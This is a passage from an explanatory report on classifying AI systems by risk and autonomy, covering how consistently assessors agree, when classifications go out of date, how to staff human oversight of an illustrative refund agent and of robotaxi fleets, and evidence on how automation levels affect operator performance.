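One of ExxonMobil's two deployed examples is a system that repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. Asked to "find and fix data gaps", it uses several specialised agents to locate the gaps, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Reviewers rated this planning C4 but permitted only A3, because an unsupervised repair can corrupt other data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste computing power. They considered restricting the system to advice (A2) workable but did not require it, because people can check the results against the original data, the agents reason in short chains of three or four steps, and staff can reverse the repairs. These reasons conflict somewhat, since staff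 cannot reverse an error that nobody notices, so the human check is important.

The other example is a system that advises engineers on oil and gas wells. It writes database queries, reads equipment drawings and calculates equipment sizes, but it sends each question to a specialist agent and does not plan a whole project, so reviewers rated it C3. They permitted only A2 because a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo, and because the system's conclusions often depend on engineers' unwritten knowledge, with no outside record to check them against. At A2, the system gives its conclusions to an engineer as advice, and she may catch a mistake.

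These cases illustrate the framework without evaluating it. Zheng and colleagues give no figures on errors or losses and no comparison with systems at other levels. They also do not yet know whether different teams assign the same grades. The procedure depends on ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaire, and they tell other organisations to use their own. A retailer without one would need another way to judge risk before choosing a permission.

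For the refund agent, a reviewer might choose C3, because it completes a task that people have defined. The ceiling would then be A3. But if clerks only check the log occasionally, nobody is supervising the small refunds, and the arrangement is closer to A4. The retailer would have to assign clerks to watch the payments or show that the agent qualifies for C4.

The four methods also respond differently if a clerk has to approve every refund:

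| Method | Agent pays up to €50 alone | Clerk approves every refund |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| ARC | High | High |
| Degree of Autonomy (impact 6) | Tier 2, with 16.6 points | Tier 3, with 5.8 points |
| ExxonMobil | A4 unless clerks supervise | A3 |

Only the formula lowers the agent's risk tier because of the clerk, and it would do so even if she approved all 2,000 refunds without reading them.

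## Do different people classify the same system alike, and does the class stay right?

A class works as shared vocabulary only if different people would give the same system the same class. If one of the retailer's risk officers would rate the refund agent "high" and another "medium" on the same facts, the rating a manager reads in the register depends partly on which officer assigned it. Inter-rater reliability is how much independent assessors agree on a system's class, beyond what chance would produce. Researchers have measured it for only a few AI frameworks, and the results are mostly poor. A class that was right at first can also become wrong, for example when someone gives the agent a new tool.

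### Measuring agreement

The percentage of cases on which two assessors agree can be misleading, because people who rarely use a class will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose assessors A and B separately decide which of 100 systems are high-risk:

| | B: high | B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: not high | 5 | 75 | 80 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

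A and B agree on 85 of the 100 systems. If A had picked 20% of the systems at random as "high" and B 15%, they would both have said "high" for 3% (0.20 × 0.15) and "not high" for 68% (0.80 × 0.85), which makes 71% agreement by chance. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. It is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

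Kappa also depends on how common each class is. If A and B had agreed that 40 systems were high-risk and 45 were not, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. It therefore helps to read the table alongside kappa. In the table above, A and B agree on only 10 of the 25 systems that either of them called high-risk, which are the systems a review board cares about most.

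The studies below use two related measures of agreement: Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two assessors, and Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for assessors who rated only some of the cases. There is no single threshold for acceptable agreement. Under one common convention, a kappa of 0.61 is "substantial", while Krippendorff considered an alpha above 0.8 satisfactory and one between 0.67 and 0.8 good enough only for tentative conclusions.

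Raters may need practice and revised instructions before they agree well. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 legal requirements from the EU's AI Act, rather than AI systems, into three categories. They first practised on 21 of the requirements and revised their written instructions until kappa reached at least 0.61 for every category. Fleiss' kappa for all 87 was then 0.69, though including the practice items may have raised it. The raters were all AI engineers or researchers at one institution, and according to the paper, their agreement shows that they were consistent, not that they read the law correctly.

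### How well people agree on the EU classes

*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by the German initiative appliedAI, which found that about 40% of companies' AI systems might be hard to classify under the draft AI Act. The figure predates the final law, so it is weak evidence of how many systems are unclear today. It also measures uncertainty, which differs from disagreement because two confident assessors can still choose different classes.

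Hanif and colleagues measured disagreement directly, also using the draft Act. They asked 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background, to classify eight short descriptions of AI systems. Four were "obvious" cases that the draft mentioned, such as a spam filter, and four were cases that earlier publications had described as difficult. Each participant classified four systems using only the legal text, then the other four using a decision tree, a branching set of 20 questions that leads to a class. The researchers rotated the cases so that eight people classified each one with the tree and eight without it.

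| Krippendorff's alpha | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases, legal background | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Obvious cases, no legal background | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Obvious cases, everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Difficult cases, legal background | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Difficult cases, no legal background | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Difficult cases, everyone | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Every value is below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions. The tree increased agreement among people without legal training on the obvious cases but reduced it on the difficult ones, where a company most needs help.

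Accuracy on the obvious cases also rose with the tree, from 21 of 32 ratings correct (65.6%) to 23 of 32 (71.9%). Everyone used the tree second, so practice alone could explain such a small gain. In *Tough Decisions?*, a shorter account of the experiment, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues acknowledge that participants learned as they went and that the order may have affected the results.

Some of the disagreement may come from the tree's first question, which is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values. Participants disagreed about the answer, since following the same questions in the same order doesn't settle what "significant harm" means. One difficult case was a system that detects a truck driver's tiredness and plays a sound to keep him driving longer. Some participants thought this violated the driver's dignity and called it prohibited, while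 others thought it benefited drivers and employers and called it high-risk. Professional background also mattered, as several people with expertise in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

### Where practitioners go wrong and what helps

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied the final version of the Act with 78 employees of a global company. They built a web tool that asks whether a system is within the Act's scope and meets the definition of AI, and then whether it matches the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. Two legal experts checked the questions. The tool can also mark a high-risk system as having transparency duties.

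In the first round, 11 people each classified an AI system from their own work while at least two researchers watched by video call. The systems included a chatbot for cybersecurity questions and software that looks for fights in footage from train cameras. In the second round, 67 people working alone used an improved version of the tool. The tool recorded how long they spent on each question and which help buttons they pressed, and they filled in a questionnaire afterwards.

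The researchers saw several people misclassify their systems, but they give no accuracy rate. The study wasn't designed to measure agreement, since participants brought their own systems and nobody compared independent ratings of the same one. The paper concludes that support such as definitions and examples led to "more consistent classification outcomes", but its data show only what people used, what they found helpful and how confident they felt. Even with researchers present to answer questions, only half of those who answered a follow-up question in the first round said they felt confident using the tool by themselves.

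The study reveals more about why people made mistakes. Several participants answered the tool's question about prohibited practices by considering how someone might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. If an engineer at the retailer made this mistake, they might report the refund agent as prohibited because a dishonest manager could use it to manipulate vulnerable customers.

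Other mistakes came from legal terms. "Safety component" has one definition in the AI Act and another in EU machinery law, so an engineer who knows the machinery rules could confidently apply the wrong one. In the second round, 21 of the 67 participants reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question of whether other EU product laws required an outside body to assess their product. The Act refers to 20 such laws, each with its own scope and procedures. People whose systems were unfinished or had many uses found classification harder because they could not say exactly what they were classifying.

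People used definitions and worked examples more than any other help. Only about 9% pressed the button for an expert's contact details, yet questionnaire respondents rated having an expert available highest. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest that most people don't need an expert, but those who do value one highly. Some people may also need an expert without realizing it, because someone who confidently misreads "safety component" has no reason to press the button. The retailer could guard against this by having an expert check a random sample of the confident answers too.

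### Tests of autonomy levels and the OECD framework

The best evidence on autonomy levels comes from *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through an online work platform and gave them short descriptions of AI systems, including a missile defence system and a program that plays Go. They made 1,831 classifications, each using one of four frameworks. Three frameworks covered only autonomy and impact. The fourth, an early version of a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covered nine characteristics.

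Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level. People rated impact more consistently than autonomy. With the most successful two-part framework, they rated impact consistently for five of eight systems and autonomy for only two. That framework called its autonomy levels "perception", "decision" and "action", according to what the system does before a person takes over. The weakest framework used "none", "low", "medium" and "high". A one-page summary of the levels also helped.

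Other differences between the two frameworks make the advantage of descriptive labels less certain. The framework with vaguer labels had four autonomy levels and the other had three, and people choosing at random would agree more often with three. Aiken's 65% threshold doesn't correct for this, whereas kappa would. The frameworks' definitions also differed in length, and Aiken tested the frameworks in separate rounds.

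People could also agree with each other and still differ from the experts. With the early OECD framework, people rated autonomy consistently for only one of seven systems, a program that predicts harmful drug interactions and leaves scientists to evaluate its predictions. For that system, 76% of raters chose medium autonomy, while the experts had chosen low. The experts also disagreed about some systems, so Aiken treats accuracy as the weaker measure.

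The participants were members of the public reading a paragraph, whereas a company's assessors could ask for documents or question the developers. But expertise may not be enough to make ratings consistent. Eleven US government staff also took part and rated impact consistently in 57% of cases and autonomy in 29%, although the group is too small for firm conclusions.

Before the OECD finished its framework, it asked in a public consultation whether people could apply the core criteria "both consistently and reliably", according to Digital Watch's *OECD launched consultations on framework for classifying AI systems*. The consultation produced more than 160 further classifications, which the working group was still analysing when Aiken wrote. *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, confirms that Aiken tested an earlier version, so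 her figures may not apply to the final one.

*Not all or nothing, not all the same* (Save, 2014) describes how a European air traffic management project classified 26 automated functions on aircraft and on the ground, but it doesn't test whether different people would classify them alike. The project team wrote a separate set of levels for each of Parasuraman and colleagues' four types of function, from acquiring information to acting.

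One of their examples was a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. Airbus had connected it to the autopilot, which could then fly the manoeuvre itself, and some people concluded that the pilot was "no longer in the loop". The team used its levels to describe the change more precisely. The system's role in the decision stayed at level 4 of 6, while its role in the action rose from level 2 to level 6 of 8. The action rating was not higher because the crew still monitored the manoeuvre and could disconnect the autopilot. Save does not say whether two assessors working separately would have given the same levels. The team also developed the levels partly from the 26 functions, so the levels would be expected to fit them.

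There is hardly any evidence on how consistently different people apply the newer AI agent scales. Zheng and colleagues leave variation between ExxonMobil's assessors to future work, and nobody has published a reliability test of ARC, of Feng and colleagues' levels, or of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. The small pilot by Cihon and colleagues comes closest to such a test.

A company can fill this gap for itself without waiting for researchers. The retailer could give two assessors from different departments the same files on 30 systems and compare their answers before they discuss them. At half an hour per system for each assessor, this would take 30 hours in total, and the disagreements would show which criteria need rewriting.

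### Letting a language model classify

Software could classify systems more cheaply and would not depend on which assessor was available. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, created 339 descriptions of AI systems and tested a language model that looks up relevant passages of the Act before it answers. The model scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones on F1, which combines the share of systems in a class that the model finds with the share of its flags for that class that are correct. For example, a model would score 0.85 if it found 73 of the benchmark's 86 high-risk descriptions and wrongly flagged 13 others.

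These scores probably overstate how well the method would work in a company. Another language model wrote each description as an example of an assigned class, which then served as the correct answer. Such descriptions are likely to be clearer than an engineer's account of an unfinished product with several uses.

The border between limited and minimal risk is a bigger problem. The Act does not define it explicitly, so Davvetas and colleagues made their own rule, under which a system has limited risk if it triggers the transparency duties in Article 50 or the data rules in Article 10. But Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, so a model could apply the benchmark's rule perfectly and still misclassify systems under the Act.

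### When a correct class goes out of date

Suppose every assessor agrees on the refund agent's class in January. By June, the retailer may have made several changes to the agent that seemed minor to the people who made them, so nobody thinks of it as a new system. A developer may have connected it to the customer database so that it can correct addresses, but this access also lets it damage or reveal personal data. A manager may have raised its payment limit.

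Model updates are harder to notice because the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. If a new model wrongly pays 3% of claims instead of 1%, wrong payments rise from 20 a day to 60. The agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale would stay the same, but its capability grade on ExxonMobil's scale could change.

The way people use an agent can change too. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. New users let the agent work without approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This looks more like a move from approving every step ("in the loop") to watching and intervening ("on the loop") than like carelessness. The figures concern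 one company's product and do not show whether the interruptions prevented serious mistakes.

If the clerks who supervise a retailer's refund agent start approving refunds in batches of 100, the register may still contain the entry "a clerk approves every refund", although nobody is reading the claims. An assessor who looked only at the developer's design would miss this change. The retailer should therefore record how clerks actually supervise the agent as well as how they are supposed to.

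### Fixed tiers or continuous measures?

Zeynep Engin and David Hand argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* (2025) that fixed tiers are no longer enough for systems that change in this way. They propose continuously tracking decision authority (who makes decisions), process autonomy (how independently the system carries out its work) and accountability (who answers for the results). People could then see a system approaching an important threshold and respond before the system crosses it.

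The retailer could track the share of refunds that the refund agent pays without a clerk's approval. If this share rose from 50% to 85% over six months, a graph would show the change, but a label such as "partly supervised" might stay the same. The share would also be more reliable than a judgement, because anyone who counted the payments in the log would get the same number. Accountability has no such natural unit, so two assessors who score it from 1 to 100 could disagree as much as two who choose a tier.

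The main objection to continuous measures is that many decisions are yes or no. The payment system either holds a refund for a clerk or pays it, and a board either approves an agent or doesn't. Someone still has to choose a threshold, and a precise measurement doesn't show where it should be. Engin and Hand accept this, since they want continuous measures to inform categories rather than replace them. Their paper argues for the approach but doesn't test whether organisations that use it notice problems sooner.

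Thresholds also create a problem when a measure moves up and down around them. If the retailer required stricter checks whenever the agent paid more than 80% of refunds on its own, the rules could change every week as that share varied between 79% and 81%. Two thresholds would avoid this. The stricter checks could start above 80% and end only after the share had stayed below 70% for a month.

### When to reclassify

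Reviewing every agent after every change would take too much staff time. If the retailer had 200 agents, each updated once a month, and a full review took four hours, the reviews would take 800 hours a month, or about five full-time staff. It would be better to define events that trigger a short check, and to repeat the full classification only if the check finds a relevant difference. The table lists possible triggers for the refund agent. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested this set of triggers.

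| Change | What may now be wrong | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or password | The systems and data the agent can reach | Any new access, which stays blocked until someone checks it |
| Higher payment limit | The size of possible losses | A limit more than 20% above the one at the last review |
| New model or instructions | The error rate and any grade based on ability | More wrong payments than before on 500 past claims |
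| New purpose | The legal class | Any use that the register does not list |
| Less careful approval | The amount of human oversight | Clerks start approving in batches or miss more than 10% of planted errors |
| Incident | Any part of the classification | Any loss larger than the assessor thought possible |

The trigger for payment limits compares the new limit with the limit at the last review, because small increases add up. If a manager raised the €50 limit by 10% every month, it would reach about €157 after a year. A rule triggered only by single increases of more than 20% would never lead to a review.

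Many of these triggers can run automatically. The payment system can refuse a higher limit until someone has updated the register, and the software that installs a new model can run the 500 test claims first. A change of purpose is harder for software to detect, because an employee can start using the same agent for a new task without changing its settings. To catch such cases, the retailer would still need a regular review in which someone asks the clerks what they now use the agent for.

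## Can a classification tell an organisation whom to assign to oversight, and how many?

An organisation that puts an AI system into service has to decide how many people will oversee it, what they need to know and whether they may stop it. The system's class mainly helps with an earlier decision, the type of oversight. At level 3 of Gartner's scale, for example, a person approves each action. A manager therefore knows that she needs staff to approve actions rather than read logs, but she can't work out from the level how many she needs.

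### Calculating the workload

The number of people depends on how much the system does, how much of that work people check and how long each check takes:

people needed = (actions per day × share reviewed × minutes per review) ÷ minutes of attentive review per person per day

The retailer's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a day. Suppose a clerk needs three minutes to read the complaint and the order record, and can review attentively for 360 minutes a day. If a clerk must approve every refund, the reviews take 6,000 minutes a day. Dividing 6,000 by 360 gives 16.7, so the retailer needs 17 clerks. The table compares this with two lighter arrangements and with a faster version of full approval.

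| Arrangement | Reviews per day | Minutes per review | Total minutes | Clerks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves every refund | 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 | 17 |
| The agent escalates 10% of requests | 200 | 3 | 600 | 2 |
| A clerk checks a 2% sample afterwards | 40 | 3 | 120 | A third of one clerk's time |
| A clerk approves every refund quickly | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 3 |

The arrangements also give clerks different chances to catch mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, clerks who review every case before approval could catch all 20 of the day's mistakes before any money leaves. With escalation, they see only the cases the agent sends them, which would include two of the mistakes if the agent chose at random, and more if it tended to send the cases it had got wrong. Clerks checking the 2% sample would see a mistake about once every two and a half days, after the customer has received the money.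 The sample can eventually show that the error rate has risen, but it prevents few individual losses.

The result depends on the assumed figure of 360 minutes. Aurora (2026) and six other companies that develop driverless vehicles described their remote staff in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, which leaves 415 minutes of active time in a shift. Tesla's staff typically spend 450 minutes at their desks. The retailer would need 15 clerks instead of 17 with May Mobility's figure, or 14 with Tesla's, if people review refunds as carefully in the seventh hour as in the first.

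The formula gives the number of people needed on duty, so the organisation will need to employ more to cover days off. If the agent runs seven days a week and each clerk works five, keeping 17 clerks on duty takes about 24 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

### When reviews get shorter

Cutting each review from three minutes to 30 seconds reduces the number of clerks needed from 17 to three. The agent's class doesn't change, because a clerk still approves every refund. A manager who looks only at the class will therefore see no loss of oversight.

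But a clerk with 30 seconds can only read the agent's summary and press a button. If the agent misread the complaint, its summary will probably contain the same mistake, and she would have to open the complaint itself to find out. She also has little reason to open it, because at this speed she meets a wrong decision only about once every 50 minutes, and she would be right 99% of the time if she approved everything unread.

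The retailer could instead have the same three clerks use their 1,080 minutes for 360 three-minute reviews. If 300 of the day's requests are for more than €50, the clerks could review all of those and a random 60 of the smaller ones. Most scales would rate this arrangement as more autonomous, because the agent pays most refunds alone. It might still prevent larger losses than 2,000 approvals at 30 seconds each. The retailer could test this by planting errors under both arrangements and comparing the value of the errors the clerks catch.

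### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers approach staffing from the other direction and ask how many machines one operator can handle. They call this number fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to set it going again:

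fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT

If a delivery robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out is 10. One operator can help 10 such robots in turn and return to the first just as it needs help again.

This schedule works only if the robots need help one after another. In practice two may need it at once, or the operator may fail to notice that one has stopped. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), added the time that a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

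fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each delivery robot waits two minutes on average, the estimate falls from 10 to 4. Waiting time includes the time a vehicle spends in a queue, the delay before the operator notices a problem and the time the operator needs to understand a new vehicle's situation. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, including these delays reduced the predicted number of vehicles per operator by up to 67%. The largest delays came from operators losing track of what was happening. Even when the aircraft were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions, including the delays reduced the prediction by 36%.

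In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to new targets. Performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. Cummings and Guerlain also suggested that performance drops noticeably once an operator is busy more than 70% of the time.

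The missile experiment can't show that the same limit applies to refunds, but it is a reason not to plan for full use of everyone's time. The two clerks who handle the refund agent's escalations would be busy for 600 of their 720 minutes, or 83%. A third clerk would lower this to 56%.

Counting machines per person makes less sense for software than for vehicles. One car can do only so much driving, but one software agent can handle 20 requests a day or 20,000. The retailer has a single refund agent, yet one clerk could answer only 120 of its 200 escalated requests. A rule such as "one supervisor for every ten agents" would therefore be a poor guide to the workload unless it also limited how much each agent did.

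### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis show how much staffing can vary within a single autonomy level. The services below all use level 4 technology, but the companies employ remote staff to help when a car encounters an unclear situation, such as an unusual road closure.

| Service | Vehicles per remote worker |
|---|---|
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| WeRide in China, 2024 | 10 |
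| Pony AI | 20 |
| WeRide in China, 2026 | 40 |
| Waymo | About 43, by division |

The Chinese company WeRide (2026) gave investors its two figures for China and said the change made labour costs "marginal". The figures for Saudi Arabia and Pony AI come from *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026) in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, which relied on an industry newsletter. The newsletter also calculated Waymo's ratio, because Waymo does not publish one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide.

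Dividing Waymo's 3,000 cars by the 70 staff on duty does not show how many cars each person supervises, because staff don't watch particular cars. They answer requests from any car in the fleet, usually within seconds, and then return to a common pool. The 70 also include a team that deals with collisions and the police, and some of the 3,000 cars may be off the road at any moment. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take about 294 employees, each working 40 hours a week.

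The useful number for planning staffing is how often cars request help. Waymo told the senator in its letter that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage for this purpose. It expects to change staff numbers as better software reduces requests per mile. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after it improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects. These percentages describe the mix of requests, not the total, but they suggest that the work of remote staff can change greatly while a car stays at the same autonomy level.

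Outsiders cannot check whether these companies have enough people, because they cannot calculate the workload without knowing how often staff intervene. All seven companies refused to disclose this, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on the letters, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The companies called the figures commercially sensitive, and May Mobility added that they would be misleading because companies do not measure them in a standard way. The senator's office also points out that no US federal standard governs remote assistance, and argues that standards should vary with the level of autonomy and be strictest for cars with no human driver on board.

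### When many systems need help at once

Average workload is a poor guide to staffing if many systems tend to need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion.

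SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and vehicles blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. At a public hearing, Waymo apologised and said that the surge had also made it slower to answer calls on the phone line for emergency crews.

A queue can form quickly. In an invented example, 70 people who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 500 cars ask in the same minute, the last one waits more than three minutes, although the same staff might have been idle for most of the previous hour. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, also noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others. Staff who treat every car as a separate case may not see which one has to move first.

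Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings, who led the research on waiting time, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

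Hiring enough remote staff for the worst day is expensive, and companies have other ways to cope. Waymo's published plans were to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they send fewer requests for help, improve its emergency procedures and keep training emergency crews. The plans did not include more remote staff. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or take cars out of service. Taking cars out of service is the most reliable of these when the whole system is overloaded, because it reduces the number of requests.

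The retailer could do the same. Suppose a courier loses a lorry full of parcels, so that claims double to 4,000 in a day and the agent escalates 20% of them instead of 10%. The clerks would have 800 cases, enough work for seven people, but only two are on duty. Customers can usually wait a day for a refund, so the simplest answer is to let the queue grow. Letting the agent pay the difficult claims itself would be dangerous, since organised fraud could also cause a sudden rise in claims.

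Automation that reduces routine work can widen this gap between ordinary and exceptional days. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, list lower staffing among the reasons for automating power plants, where labour makes up more than half of operating and maintenance costs. Designers of small modular reactors plan to run them with fewer people, which the regulator has identified as a potential safety issue. O'Hara and Higgins explain that plants still need people when the automation fails or something happens that designers did not foresee. A staffing plan based on normal operation may leave too few people for these situations, particularly since people can perform worse when a highly automated system fails.

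### Competence and the power to stop

Adding overseers does not help if they can't recognise a mistake. An autonomy level shows whether they will judge individual proposals or look for patterns in logs, but not which subject they need to understand, such as refunds or oil wells.

Companies with driverless cars set the qualifications staff need by task as well as by vehicle. Waymo certifies its staff for each type of request, and its software sends a request only to someone certified for it. A simple request might be to check whether a car is clean, and a harder one to suggest a path around an obstacle. May Mobility trains people in simulations, then on private roads and finally under supervision on public ones. The retailer could likewise let any clerk approve a refund for a late parcel but send suspected fraud to someone with experience of it.

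People disagree about what counts as competence. About half of Waymo's remote staff work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that people who influence cars on American roads should hold American licences. Waymo replies that these workers never drive the cars, that it trains them on the road rules where the cars operate, and that only staff in the United States handle the most complex events. It is useful to know that someone once passed a driving test, but a licence is not evidence that they can judge a scene through a camera.

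The senator's office also reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Waymo's cars can reject advice, but this one followed it. A worker who can only advise may therefore still need the knowledge to make a safety decision.

Companies with similar technology also give their staff different powers to intervene. Aurora's staff can send guidance to a truck but cannot drive it. Tesla's staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Specially trained staff at Waymo could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though by February 2026 they had done so only in training.

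The power to halt payments matters most for the refund agent. The faulty update described earlier would cost the retailer €6,000 a day. If a clerk noticed the false claims but had to wait for a manager to stop the agent, each hour would cost another €250. A clerk with her own stop button could end the losses at once, but she might still wait for the manager unless she knew that nobody would blame her for a false alarm.

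### What rules require of overseers

The EU's AI Act ties a system's legal class to the competence and power of its overseers, but rarely to their number. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

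A company could satisfy the Act's wording about training and authority and still have too few people, although a court might decide that an overseer with 30 seconds per case lacks the "necessary support". The Act gives a number only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The size of the team still depends on the number of matches. If two people check each match and each person takes three minutes per match, 100 matches a day require 600 minutes of work, and 1,000 require 6,000.

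None of these duties will cover the refund agent, which is not high-risk, so its staffing remains the retailer's own decision.

Shipping rules also separate responsibility from numbers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has described four degrees of autonomy:

1. The crew operates a ship with some automated functions.
2. People elsewhere control the ship, with a crew on board.
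3. People elsewhere control the ship, with no crew on board.
4. The ship makes its own decisions.

While preparing a code for autonomous ships, an IMO working group agreed in 2022 that every ship should have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master might work on shore but must have the means to intervene. The IMO planned a voluntary code for 2026 and a binding one in force from 2032.

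Every ship therefore has a master, whatever its degree of autonomy, but the degree affects where the master may be. The IMO's principles of safe manning, adopted in 2011, list automation as one of many factors in deciding the size of a conventional ship's crew, along with the ship's size, engines, cargo and route. The country where the ship is registered then approves a minimum crew for that ship.

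The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems partly by how much authority a person has over them. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with one, and level 3 covers advanced automation. The person keeps full authority at level 1 and in the lower half of level 2, shares it with the system in the upper half of level 2, and has limited authority or none at level 3. An airline that knows a system's level therefore knows roughly who makes the final decision and what its pilots must be able to override.

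EASA considers the number of pilots separately from the level of an aircraft's AI, using different evidence. Manufacturers had proposed that one pilot could fly an airliner during the cruise while the other rested. A study for EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The study examined factors including fatigue, workload and what happens if the only pilot on duty falls ill. An airline could not infer any of these from the AI's level.

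## Do autonomy levels change how systems are designed?

The case for giving designers autonomy levels depends on three claims: levels predict how well people will work with a system, designers use levels to decide what to automate, and the resulting systems are better. Each claim needs its own evidence, because designers may never read a prediction that experiments confirm, and a team that discusses levels can still build a dangerous machine.

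### Predicting how people will perform

Suppose the retailer lets its agent judge refund claims in place of its clerks. While the agent works properly, customers get their money faster and clerks have less to do. If it breaks down, clerks who have not judged a claim for months may struggle to take over. Researchers call this trade-off the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which several of them tested the idea using 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two versions of a system with different degrees of automation ("DOA"). A version had a higher degree if it automated a later function in the sequence from acquiring information to acting, or automated the same function more fully.

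The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by results, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if more automation always went with a higher result, −1 if it always went with a lower one, and 0 if there was no consistent direction.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
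| Main task after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Other tasks while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 |
| Other tasks after the automation broke down | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what is going on) | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation came with better routine performance on the main task and worse performance after a breakdown, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The taus also show only the direction of an effect, because the meta-analysis counted two versions as tied unless they differed significantly and ignored the size of the difference. A designer therefore cannot tell from −0.34 whether operators were two seconds slower or lost control of the system.

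The trade-off was sharpest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this line, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, though only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The refund agent would cross the line if it went from showing a clerk the signs of fraud in a claim to telling her to refuse it. The researchers' explanation is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and can take over more easily. They recommend keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions if a poor recovery would be serious.

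The meta-analysis found no safe middle level. Each increase in automation seemed to add some benefit and some risk, so a designer still has to decide which matters more. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found a similar risk in an experiment with simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, participants with less automation resolved it faster.

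### The objection from nuclear control rooms

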